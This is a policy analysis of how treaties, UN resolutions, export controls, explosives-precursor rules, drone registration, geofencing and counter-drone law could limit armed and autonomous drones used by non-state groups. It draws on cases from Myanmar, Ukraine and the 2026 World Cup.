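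Resolution 2370 reaffirmed the binding duty from 2001, but the Council mostly only urged or encouraged states to take further steps, such as securing stockpiles, marking small arms so investigators can trace them, and cooperating at borders. Those steps suit rifles looted from an army depot better than drones bought online, since a shop usually cannot know that a customer is a terrorist.

The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee took up drones more directly in October 2022, when it met in Mumbai and New Delhi and adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technologies. The declaration covered drones, social media and online fundraising, and the committee promised guiding principles on each. The principles on drones, known as the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, followed in December 2023. They advise governments on assessing the threat, regulating drones and working with manufacturers,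 among other things. The declaration and the principles are voluntary, so they can help willing governments but put little pressure on others.

### Could a duty like Resolution 1540 cover armed drones?

Resolution 1540 is the Security Council's most demanding measure against non-state weapon makers. The Council adopted it in April 2004, a few months after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires all states to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors, including individuals, from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also keep track of the relevant materials, protect them physically and control their export.

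The ban already covers the means of delivering these weapons, including drones and other unmanned systems, but only if they are specially designed for the purpose. It therefore does not cover a commercial drone carrying a grenade.

The Council could adapt the first half of Resolution 1540 to armed drones fairly easily. It could order states to criminalize building or possessing an armed drone without state authority, with heavier penalties if the drone selects its own targets. This would change little in countries whose explosives and terrorism laws already cover most of these acts. States that have joined the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings must also punish anyone who attacks a public place with an explosive device, which would include one carried by a drone. The new order would help most where the police can act only after an attack, or where the law does not cover converting a drone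 to select its own targets.

Nuclear-style material accounting would be much harder to apply to small autonomous weapons. States can account for small quantities of enriched uranium because it is rare and they know which sites hold it. They cannot track consumer drones this way, and a perception model can be copied any number of times without anything going missing. Any accounting would have to concentrate on scarcer things, above all explosives, which export licensing of drone components would not cover.

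A resolution like this might be easier to agree on than a treaty in Geneva. Russia and the United States do not want limits on their own autonomous weapons, and a duty aimed at non-state actors would not impose any. The hardest part would be agreeing on which groups it covered. Ukraine reportedly sent drones and operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in Syria, and Iran has supplied several armed movements. Governments that support such groups would probably want exceptions for them, and five countries on the Security Council have a veto.

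Some governments objected in 2004 that the Security Council was legislating for countries that had no vote on it. Most have cooperated anyway, and more than 180 states have reported to the committee that monitors Resolution 1540, but a report about a law is not evidence that anyone enforces it. Even a well-drafted law would have little effect in the parts of Mali and Myanmar that armed groups control.

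### Why the missile regime leaves out small drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement in which 35 countries restrict their exports of missiles, drones and related technology. It began in 1987 as an effort to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, so its founders applied the strictest controls to systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres.

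Governments have more discretion over a second category, which includes drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load. Some drones with spraying equipment have a separate entry because of fears about chemical and biological weapons.

An FPV drone typically carries a kilogram or two for 10 or 20 kilometres. The main threshold is at least 15 times that range and at least 250 times that load. The regime's founders were not trying to control small aircraft with small loads.

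Lowering the regime's thresholds would not solve the problem. A limit low enough to include FPV drones would also include the camera drones that wedding photographers use, so governments would have to license an enormous civilian trade. The regime also covers only exports, so it does not affect someone who buys a drone made in their own country. China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones, is not a member.

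In 2020 the United States relaxed its export policy on large, slow drones so that it could sell more of them. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that existing arrangements cover only parts of the threat and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

### What landmines suggest

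There is still a reasonable case for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Armed groups do not get all their drones from shops, and factory-made autonomous weapons would probably be more reliable than anything a small group could build. If armies buy large numbers of them, soldiers will lose some and corrupt officials will sell others. Treaty rules on transfers and stockpiles could reduce both. A treaty might also stigmatize the weapons and prompt governments to pass criminal laws they would otherwise neglect.

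Landmines are the best available test of these claims. Antipersonnel mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons that explode when a person steps on or approaches them. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans them, but armed groups can make their own.

The Mine Ban Treaty greatly reduced the supply of mines from states. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that produce them has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen. Open trade in mines has almost ended, partly because some countries that never joined, including the United States, stopped exporting them. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, although the end of several wars and the clearance of old minefields also contributed.

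Armed groups responded to the Mine Ban Treaty by making more of their own mines. Colombia made antipersonnel mines a crime in 2002 and destroyed the last of its army's stockpile in 2004. Its recorded mine victims nevertheless peaked in 2006, at about 1,200, largely because the FARC and other groups were laying improvised mines. By 2018, improvised mines caused more than half of all recorded mine casualties worldwide, according to the Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners for the ban. The treaty might still have saved lives in these wars, since armed groups might have laid more mines if they could also have obtained factory-made ones.

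The stigma against antipersonnel mines affected some armed groups. More than 50 have signed a pledge against the mines organised by Geneva Call, a Swiss charity. Groups that want recognition as future governments have a reason to sign, and a similar pledge on autonomous weapons might attract some of Myanmar's resistance groups, but probably not Islamic State.

The convention banning antipersonnel mines has changed national law unevenly. Britain's Landmines Act of 1998 punishes making or possessing such a mine with up to 14 years in prison, but fewer than half of the convention's members have passed laws specifically to implement it. States can also withdraw, as Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland did between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

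Autonomous drones would be harder to control by treaty. Antipersonnel mines have no civilian use, so governments could ban them outright without disrupting any other industry. Many armies had also decided they could manage without mines, whereas both sides in Ukraine are trying to make their drones more autonomous. Few states are likely to destroy their drone stocks, and the destruction of mine stocks was the Ottawa Convention's clearest success.

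A ban on transferring autonomous weapons to non-state groups would not require states to give up their own, and the CCW's protocol on mines already contains a similar rule. The ban would not stop someone from converting a drone at home, but it would make it harder for an armed group to get a finished weapon from a friendly government. The CCW's members have until 2028 to add the rules on transfer and diversion that Armenia found missing from the September draft.

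## Controls on parts, computers and explosives

Someone building an autonomous weapon at home is not party to any treaty but still has to buy a drone, a small computer and an explosive. Governments can regulate the sellers. Such regulation works best when an item has few sellers and few legitimate buyers, and when an attacker's purchase looks unusual to the seller.

| Input | Sellers | Innocent buyers | Does a suspicious purchase stand out? |
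|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and drone parts | Thousands of shops and websites, mostly selling Chinese goods | Millions of hobbyists, farmers, photographers and firms | Rarely, unless somebody buys in bulk |
| Small AI computers | A few large manufacturers and a great many resellers | Students, researchers, robotics firms, factories | Almost never |
| 3D printers | Many manufacturers | Schools, workshops, hobbyists | Almost never |
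| Explosives, and chemicals for making them | Few for explosives, more for the chemicals | Licensed firms, and a fairly small number of private people | Often |

The number of innocent buyers matters because even a good check flags some of them. Suppose ten plotters and a million innocent people buy drones in a year, and a check flags 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The police would get about 10,000 names, nine of them plotters. If the plotters instead needed something that only a thousand innocent people buy, the same check would produce 19 names, nine of them plotters, and a small police team could visit all 19 people in a week.

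### China's export rules

Thousands of sellers offer drones, but most of their goods come from China. The Chinese company DJI has about 70 per cent of the world's consumer market, according to Paterson and Khalil, and Chinese factories make many of the motors, chips and battery cells in other companies' drones. China's export rules could therefore affect more builders than any other country's.

China has repeatedly tightened those rules. In September 2023 it began requiring licences to export certain drones, engines and radio equipment, and put temporary limits on some consumer models. A year later it lifted the temporary limits but added infrared cameras, target-marking lasers and precise motion sensors to its control list. It also announced a ban on exporting any other civilian drone for military or terrorist purposes, as Fortune (2024) reported.

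China's newest rules took effect on 18 November 2026. Exporters now need licences for more kinds of engine, autopilot, radio and motor, and must tell customs who will use the goods and for what, according to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026). The licences apply above set performance levels, so they mostly affect large or long-range aircraft. Some of the listed engines go into the Shahed attack drones that Russia assembles. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China for the rules but said they left out some critical components, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026).

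The ban on exports for terrorist use is the part most relevant to small groups, but an exporter can comply only if it knows what the buyer intends. A company shipping a container can ask for paperwork and check it, but a website selling one camera drone to a private address has little way of learning this, because someone planning an attack would give the same answers as a photographer.

The best evidence on the effect of China's controls comes from Ukraine. ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the restrictions had delayed deliveries and raised costs but had not stopped the flow of parts. Customs data show that China directly supplied nearly 90 per cent of the drone parts that Ukraine imported in early 2024, but only 28 per cent between January and August 2026. The real drop was smaller, since Chinese factories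 very likely made many of the parts that customs recorded as Polish or Czech. Vyriy, for example, a Ukrainian company that bought nearly 90 per cent of its components from China three years ago, now gets 70 to 80 per cent from Ukrainian factories.

Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, another Ukrainian manufacturer, said that switching from Chinese to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount. With prices 60 per cent higher, a fixed budget would buy 37.5 per cent fewer drones, so the rest of the loss would have to come from the limited capacity of Western factories. Ukraine has reportedly obtained an exemption from the European Union to keep buying in China, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026). Militarnyi points out that Russia could get components with Beijing's approval, while Ukraine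 has no such ties. Rules that look neutral may therefore hurt Ukraine more than Russia.

Controls that raise the price of ordinary components would barely affect a small group, because it buys so few drones. If a drone costs $500, a 60 per cent increase adds $300, which a plotter pays once or twice. An army that needs hundreds of thousands of drones has to do without many of them.

### Myanmar's supply squeeze

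Myanmar's resistance groups fall between those extremes because they need drones in large numbers but have no state to buy them. They lost supplies and faced better jammers within about a year of each other, which makes Myanmar the closest case to a natural test of supply controls.

In September 2024 Myanmar's army asked China to block exports of drone parts and other dual-use goods to the resistance, according to ACLED. The clampdown began that November, according to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the London School of Economics. The army also began issuing jammers in bulk during 2024. The resistance's recorded strike events fell from more than 130 in January 2024 to fewer than 40 in February 2025. ACLED attributes the fall to jammers and disrupted supplies, "among other factors".

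DW reports that strikes were already falling sharply in early 2024, many months before the clampdown, so the clampdown cannot have started the decline. The jammers may not have started it either, because a ceasefire brokered by China halted the resistance's largest offensive in January 2024. The number of strikes was therefore unusually high at the start and would probably have dropped anyway.

It is harder to divide the blame for what happened next, because jamming and shortages multiply each other. Roughly,

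number of flights = (budget ÷ price of a drone) × average flights before a drone is lost

Supply controls raise the price of drones, and jammers reduce the number of flights each drone survives. An expert told ACLED that the kind of farm drone the groups convert cost about $3,000 in 2023 and $6,250 by 2025. On a fixed budget, that price rise alone would cut 130 strikes a month to about 62. Jamming and other factors would have to account for the remaining drop to 40.

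By this rough estimate, higher prices hurt the groups more than jammers did, but the estimate probably overstates the effect of China's export controls. ACLED also attributes the price rise to inflation, the fall of Myanmar's currency and China's closure of some border crossings, which forced smugglers onto costlier routes. Some of the rise may have come before the clampdown. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out drones that groups could not find at any price.

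Comparing the decline in strikes across places would be more informative than the national total. Jammers protect particular bases and roads, whereas a shortage affects a group wherever it fights. If strikes declined as much where the army had no jammers, supply would be the likelier cause. Neither ACLED nor Arnold makes that comparison. ACLED found that groups facing jammers became more cautious with the drones they had left, and a group would have even more reason for caution if a replacement cost twice as much.

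Fighters and analysts blame both causes. The IT engineer who complained to DW about jamming also said Chinese controls had made it "really, really hard" to buy or build more drones. Zachary Abuza, who studies the region's insurgencies at the National War College in Washington, thought China had slowed the groups' purchases but not stopped them, because there are so many suppliers.

A few months earlier, *Too Little, Too Late* (Abuza and Nyein Nyein Thant Aung, 2025) had described a rapid increase in drone warfare by both sides over the previous year. This is consistent with ACLED's falling count of strike events if the resistance was using more of its drones in battles, which that count leaves out.

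The resistance also faced army counter-offensives that used more than 70,000 new conscripts. China pressed ethnic armies along its border to stop supplying ammunition to other groups, and Arnold describes the resulting shortage as grave. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* adds that the resistance's fragmented command made coordinated operations hard to scale up.

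China's controls worked as well as they did in Myanmar because China supplied most of the drones, shared a border with the buyers and wanted the army they were fighting to survive. China was meanwhile selling to the army, which bought a first batch of 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones in mid-2024. A plotter in a European or American city faces no comparable restrictions. Even in Myanmar, the controls made drones scarcer but did not remove them from the war.

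### Tracing captured drones

Investigators can also trace weapons that armed groups have already used. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation, sends field teams to photograph captured weapons and record their serial numbers. It then asks the manufacturer who bought each weapon, asks that buyer the same question, and continues until someone has no record or will not answer.

CAR worked with the UN's counter-terrorism office (UNOCT) on the *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), which identifies six ways armed groups get drones and finds that they rely mainly on commercial sources. Its acquisition figures come from only 21 governments, about one in nine UN members, and few of them reported seeing armed drones. The survey is therefore more reliable on how armed groups get drones than on how many they get.

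Tracing was useful against Islamic State because the group bought in bulk. In a 2020 study of its purchasing, CAR repeatedly found small companies in Turkey that had bought goods for the group. Once governments identify such a company, they can watch it or shut it down. A lone buyer of one drone may also leave a record, but the police are unlikely to look for it until they have a suspect or a wrecked drone.

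### Small AI computers

A drone that picks its own targets needs a computer on board. The best-known examples are the resold Nvidia minicomputers in the Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia. Ruberry treats them as a sign of how hard it is to keep technology from America's adversaries.

People familiar with unpublished data told Bloomberg that Russia was getting nearly 90 per cent of its sanctioned critical technology from China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. The Moscow Times cites the figure as evidence of growing dependence on China. The share could have risen because Chinese companies sold more or because sanctions closed routes through other countries, but in either case Russia still had a supplier.

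Governments have had more success in tracking data-centre chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and go to a limited number of large customers. Robot computers cost a few hundred dollars each, and universities, factories and hobbyists all buy them. To stop resale, thousands of small dealers would have to check every customer and trust their answers.

Sanctions also do not apply to most people who might build a weapon at home. They cover named countries, companies and individuals, and a private citizen elsewhere can legally buy the same computer from a shop. Licensing every buyer would burden students and robotics researchers, and a plotter's order for a single computer would look like theirs. A large order might stand out, and Russell expects that intelligence services could spot people stockpiling components.

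### The American ban on new foreign drones

The United States has restricted drone sales mainly because of where the drones are made. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the country, added drones to its "Covered List" of products that pose a national security risk. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) lists all drones and critical drone components "produced in a foreign country", although many people know the decision as the DJI ban.

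The government's main reasons for the ban were spying, data theft and dependence on foreign factories. It also cited drug cartels, the crowds at the 2026 World Cup and the risk of attacks, and argued that American production would reduce all of these threats. This argument makes sense if the fear is that a foreign government could use a manufacturer's software to disable or misuse drones in American skies. It does not work for home-made weapons, because a plotter could arm an American drone just as well as a Chinese one. The ban does not require anyone to check who buys a drone.

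The FCC (2025) explained that its restrictions still let companies import and sell drone models it had already approved, and let owners keep flying theirs. In January 2026 it exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared for its own purchases and products with more than 65 per cent American content by cost. Those exemptions end on 1 January 2028, according to *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

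The FCC exempted components made by Nvidia, Sony, Samsung and other companies from its import ban, according to TV Technology's *FCC Exempts Some Drones, Accessories From Import Ban on Foreign-Made UAVs*. The ban therefore does little to restrict onboard computers. DJI received no exemption. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* reports that the FCC has since revoked some existing approvals for DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel, and that the ban faces legal challenges.

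Farmers will bear part of the cost of these restrictions. American growers and crop consultants rely on popular foreign drones to inspect fields, spray crops and manage irrigation, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026). They can keep the drones they have, so the cost will come later, when those wear out and the newest replacements are not on sale. Paterson and Khalil warn of similar trouble for police and emergency services that fly DJI drones.

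American manufacturers should gain from less competition, but many still need Chinese parts. In August 2026 China ordered stricter case-by-case reviews of drone exports to the United States. *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains* (McNabb, 2026) describes this as a further difficulty for companies already adapting to the American rules. The ban may be worth these difficulties as a way to prevent espionage or build up an industry, but it offers very little protection against home-made weapons.

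### 3D printers

Paterson and Khalil want governments to make specific policies for 3D printing because it is an easy way to improve a drone. They cite the 2023 arrest of a PhD student in Britain who had used a 3D printer to build a "kamikaze" drone for Islamic State. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports in *Do not try this at home!* (2025) that resistance groups in Myanmar have printed fixed-wing drones. It suggests that governments might register or certify printers, regulate design files, or work with companies to add detection algorithms to printing software.

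These ideas come largely from the debate about guns. Police around the world have seized more printed firearms each year since 2020. A New York bill in 2023 proposed criminal background checks for people buying printers that can make guns, and in 2025 Manhattan's district attorney asked a printer manufacturer to install software that recognises gun parts. Hobbyists and digital-rights campaigners object that printers are general-purpose tools, many run on open-source software that owners can change, and automatic checks would block harmless objects while missing some weapons.

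The objections are stronger for drones. Many countries ban unlicensed gun parts, so the software can at least check for illegal shapes, but drone wings and frames are legal, and their shape does not show what the owner plans to do with them. Printers also cannot make the motors, chips and battery cells that a drone needs, and even Ukraine's drone industry depends on China for many of these. Restricting printers would achieve little while shops sell ready-made frames.

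Registering printers would give the police a long list of schools, dental laboratories, engineers and hobbyists, on which a PhD student would not stand out. The burden would fall on researchers and small firms that use printers every day, and the register would mainly help investigators confirm what they already suspected.

Regulating design files makes more sense when the object itself is illegal. New South Wales, Australia, made it a crime in 2015 to possess digital blueprints for making guns, and governments could treat files for munitions the same way. UNIDIR also suggests learning from controls on blank-firing guns, which criminals convert to fire live rounds. Converted weapons make up about 40 per cent of the guns seized each year in the Netherlands. A blank-firing pistol is already close to being a weapon, so regulators can require manufacturers to make it hard to convert. No comparable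 design change would prevent misuse of a printer, which can make almost anything.

### Explosives and the chemicals used to make them

Nearly every armed group that attacks with drones uses them to deliver explosives, which are the hardest part of the weapon for a private person to buy. Commercial explosives go to mines, quarries and demolition firms that need licences and must account for their stock. A plotter in a country at peace usually has to make the explosive at home, which is dangerous. Governments cannot ban all the necessary chemicals for everyone, because some have ordinary uses.

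The European Union has regulated these "explosives precursors" since September 2014, and a stricter regulation has applied since February 2021. Members of the public may not buy the most dangerous chemicals above set strengths unless their country offers licences and grants them one. Companies and farmers can buy them for their work, but the seller must check the customer's identity and trade and keep a record for 18 months. The public can buy a second group of chemicals freely, but sellers have to watch for suspicious orders.

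Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions involving either group within 24 hours, even if they refused the sale. Companies must also report significant thefts and losses. Few private individuals want restricted chemicals, so a customer who cannot explain what one is for stands out far more than someone buying a camera drone. Reports from chemical suppliers have led to arrests, including one in Texas in 2011.

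The evidence that the European rules prevent attacks is weaker than the case for them in principle. The European Commission concluded in 2017 that the first regulation had helped reduce the threat. Fewer of the chemicals were on the market, partly because some retailers had stopped selling them, and companies were reporting more suspicious orders. These changes suggest that sellers were complying, but they do not show how many bombs the rules prevented.

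The rules also had serious failures. UNIDIR lists the attacks in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 among those in which Islamic State's followers used an explosive made from commercially available materials. All three happened after the first regulation took effect. In 2018 the Commission judged the rules inadequate, partly because they varied between countries and many sellers did not know about them.

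In the following years most jihadists who carried out attacks in Europe used knives or vehicles. The tighter rules on chemicals may have contributed, but Islamic State was also losing the territory where it had trained bomb-makers, and a knife attack is simpler than a bombing under any rules. There are too few cases to separate these causes.

The rules on explosives are a stronger control than anything on electronics, even if their effect is uncertain. They apply to a step that almost any plot to arm a drone must include, and the burden they impose is modest. Some hobbyists lose access to products or have to apply for a licence, and shops have to train their staff, but most professional users can work much as before. The rules also work against bombs that have nothing to do with drones, so they would be worth keeping even if nobody ever built an autonomous weapon in a garage.

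Chemical controls are weakest in wars. Myanmar's new resistance groups were making bombs from local materials before they had drones, and insurgents elsewhere can capture munitions or buy them from corrupt soldiers. Chemical controls have the most effect on lone plotters and small cells in countries with working police forces, the groups that controls on drone parts affect least.

Controls on explosives also depend on somebody acting on the reports. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in July 2011 and then shot dead 69 others, had registered a farm business and bought chemicals through it. Norwegian customs gave his name to the security service months before the attacks, after he ordered from a chemical supplier in Poland, but the service did not follow it up. A commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that the service could have become aware of Breivik earlier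 if it had worked better, but found no grounds for saying that it could and should have averted the attacks.

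## Drone rules and counter-drone defence

Anyone who gets a drone despite sales controls is still subject to rules on where they may fly it. Police and security agencies may also try to stop a drone that flies where it isn't allowed. The flight rules mostly affect people who mean no harm. Equipment that could stop an attacker exists, but few places have it.

### Registration and Remote ID

To register a drone, the owner gives the authorities a name and contact details and receives a number. American hobbyists register once and use the same number for all their drones, while commercial pilots register each aircraft. The European Union had more than two million registered operators by the end of 2024, about 20 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026).

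People on the ground cannot read a registration number on a drone overhead, so governments added Remote ID, a legal requirement that drones broadcast their identity and position in flight. *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a rule from the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires new drones to broadcast an identifier, their position, altitude and speed, the time, and the position of the control station, which is roughly where the pilot is. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's position. Drones without Remote ID may fly only in designated areas, such as a model-aircraft club's field, and must stay within the pilot's sight.

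The FAA exempts home-built drones from its Remote ID rules for manufacturers, but their owners must still attach a Remote ID module or stay in a designated area. The module's producer must declare to the FAA that it meets the requirements, but attaching it is up to the builder, and the penalty for a missing transmitter is unlikely to deter someone planning to kill people. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Remote ID (RID)*, Britain will extend Remote ID to privately built camera drones of 100 grams or more in January 2028. It will face the same difficulty with builders who don't comply.

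Remote ID can still help the police indirectly. If nearly all harmless pilots broadcast, Paterson and Khalil argue, officers can treat an unidentified drone near a sensitive site as potentially hostile. How well this works depends on how many people comply. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near a site over a season, and one is an attacker's and does not broadcast. If 95 per cent of the others broadcast, an unidentified drone has about a 1 in 51 chance of being the attacker's. If only half do, the chance is about 1 in 500. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* predicted low compliance among owners of older drones and advised against relying on Remote ID alone.

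The police also need to be able to use Remote ID signals, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that local forces knew little about the system. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024, since updated), the FAA has built a system for looking up registrations and demonstrated it to local officers in March 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) aimed to finish a police app by August 2025, but in January 2026 the GAO was still waiting for an update on it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, opted out of the FAA's system and has no direct access to its drone data.

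### Geofencing and DJI's decision

Geofencing is software in a drone that warns about or blocks flight in restricted areas. DJI introduced it in 2013. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, the company added no-fly zones around places such as government buildings after one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. Its drones would not take off inside these zones and slowed to a hover at the edge. Pilots with official permission could ask DJI to unlock a zone.

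DJI replaced these blocks with warnings that pilots can ignore. It started in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024 and extended the change to the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). It began doing the same in the rest of the world that November.

DJI argued that aviation law makes the pilot responsible for a flight, and that regulators had not made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. It also complained that pilots could get instant FAA permission to fly near an airport but then had to wait for DJI's staff to unlock the drone, which delayed emergency services. The company reported no evidence of increased risk after the change in Europe.

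Paterson and Khalil dispute part of this, listing American, British, European and Japanese rules as requiring geofencing. The FAA told Popular Science that it does not require geofencing. The European Commission's plan leaves blocking for future assessment and proposes extending existing "geo-awareness" requirements to more small drones.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, criticised the removal of automatic geofencing, saying there was substantial evidence that it had improved aviation safety. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace rules. Less than a week before DJI removed the blocks in the United States, one of its drones reportedly hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. Because the blocks were still in place, the collision shows that they did not keep every drone out of temporarily restricted airspace, but it is not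 evidence about what happened after their removal.

The decision makes little direct difference to a garage builder, because a drone assembled from parts has only the restrictions its builder installs. It may indirectly make defence harder. If careless pilots enter restricted airspace more often, the police must rule out more harmless drones before they find a dangerous one.

Paterson and Khalil want governments to make working safety features a condition of sale and have customs officers seize drones that lack them. The European Commission has moved partly in this direction. According to Unmanned Airspace, it planned to propose rules by the third quarter of 2026 that would prevent small drones from taking off until someone had entered an operator's number. Such rules would make factory-made drones easier to trace, but their effect on home-built ones would again depend on the builder.

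### From detection to response

Counter-drone systems detect, track or stop drones. Their operators must spot and follow an object in the air, then work out whether it is a drone, whether it has permission to be there and whether it is dangerous, before deciding how to respond. Officials at the 2026 football World Cup estimated they had about 90 seconds between detecting a drone and having to decide, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026).

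Defenders use radar, radio receivers and cameras to detect drones. Each kind of sensor picks up something different, and both drones and surroundings vary, so Paterson and Khalil conclude that no single system can protect a site against every threat. Suppose two sensors each detect 80 per cent of drones. If their failures are unrelated, together they detect 96 per cent. The combined rate is lower if the same conditions hamper both, and each extra sensor adds false alarms.

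Good detection is not enough, because every later step can also fail. If operators detect 96 per cent of drones, correctly identify 90 per cent of those in time and stop 90 per cent of the ones they identify, they stop 78 per cent of all drones.

The response can be as mild as asking the pilot to land. Stronger measures include jamming the drone's radio link and taking over, catching or destroying the drone. At the World Cup, officials avoided methods likely to drop debris on a crowd. They chose one system that catches drones in a net and tows them away, and another that takes over the control link and lands them at a set spot.

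### When there is no pilot to find

Most responses to drones at public events have relied on finding the pilot. Autonomy Global's *FIFA’s World Cup Will Be America’s Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test* reports that sensors at big events detected more than 1,400 drones flying illegally, and that the FBI has used technical means to stop about 175 in recent years, or about one in eight. In the other cases, teams on the ground looked for the operator, increasingly with help from police drones. At the Super Bowl, agents could get a view of a suspected operator within about 60 seconds.

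An autonomous drone may have no pilot nearby. If so, officers could not end the flight by talking to someone, and they would lose their quickest evidence of intent, the pilot's actions and explanation. They would have to judge the drone by its behaviour alone, in the same 90 seconds. Fines also deter people less if they do not expect to be near the drone when the police arrive.

This is a smaller loss than the one-in-eight figure suggests, because that figure mostly describes hobbyists, who have little reason to hide. Police already struggle to find operators who do. GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety*, which summarizes its work on Remote ID, lists locating the operator among the biggest challenges for police. Reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day in December 2018 and disrupted about 1,000 flights, and Sussex Police never identified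 anyone responsible. Autonomy would make such cases more common and require more detective work, preferably before a launch.

### Who may stop a drone

Until December 2025 no state or local officer in the United States could lawfully bring down a drone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), intercepting a drone's signals could break wiretapping law, taking control of it could count as computer hacking, and destroying it could violate laws that protect aircraft. Congress had exempted the Justice Department and DHS from these laws in 2018, but the two departments could not keep up with demand. Since then, according to CSIS, stadiums and other venues have asked them for help 121,000 times and received it 77 times.

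The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison staff. Under rules that took effect on 1 July 2026, officers who complete an online course may detect drones and warn their operators. Officers must complete a two-week FBI course in Alabama before they may stop drones. They may act only against a credible threat, in proportion to it and with approved equipment. Their agency must report each intervention within 48 hours. The new powers expire at the end of 2031, according to the FCC (2026).

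After the Gatwick closure, Britain passed the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, which lets a police officer order a pilot to land a drone and, in some circumstances, search people and vehicles for one. These powers are useful against careless or lazy pilots, but an order to land has no effect on a drone that flies without a pilot.

In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because doing so would kill innocent people on board. That objection does not apply to drones, which carry nobody, but the ruling's limits on using the military inside the country still apply.

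| Country | Who may stop a drone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal agencies, and since 2026 local officers with FBI training | Few trained officers, and the local powers expire in 2031 |
| Britain | Police, with powers extended in 2021 | The power to order a landing needs a pilot |
| Germany | As of March 2026, the government was changing the law so that the armed forces could act over critical infrastructure, and drafting powers for police | The reforms were unfinished, and the constitution restricts military action at home |
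| Australia | Police in exceptional circumstances, with wider police powers under consideration | Owning or using a jammer is illegal, with narrow exemptions |

Paterson and Khalil describe the positions of Germany and Australia. The American approach places counter-drone powers closest to where they are needed, but it depends on training. By 1 July 2026, the FBI had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police forces.

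### The 2026 World Cup

The United States hosted 78 World Cup matches in 11 cities between 11 June and 19 July 2026. The tournament was the largest test so far of American counter-drone defence, but it only partly tested the new law because the rules for local officers took effect on 1 July. About 60 of these officers therefore began the tournament as temporary federal officers under federal supervision. The FAA banned drones within three and a half miles of each stadium during matches, and the government threatened fines of up to $100,000.

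Officials published running totals. Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026) gives the figures for Kansas City, and ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) gives the first national count. The later totals appear in DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) and The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026).

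| Place and date | Drones detected | Drones seized |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, to 18 June | 22 | 16 |
| All American host cities, to 20 June | More than 600 | Not given |
| All American host cities, early July | 1,139 | More than 500 |
| All American host cities, whole tournament | Nearly 1,600 | More than 700 |

The authorities seized about 44 per cent of the drones they detected, but they may not have brought all of those down in flight. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) quotes FBI director Kash Patel as saying that "we took down over 700 drones". But in early July officials reported stopping just over 300 drones without force and seizing more than 500. If both figures cover the same drones, the FBI got about 200 in some other way, presumably from their pilots.

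Detections fell from about 60 a day in the first ten days to an average of about 40 over the whole tournament. The seizures may have deterred some pilots, but the later rounds also had fewer matches each day, so the fall is not good evidence of deterrence.

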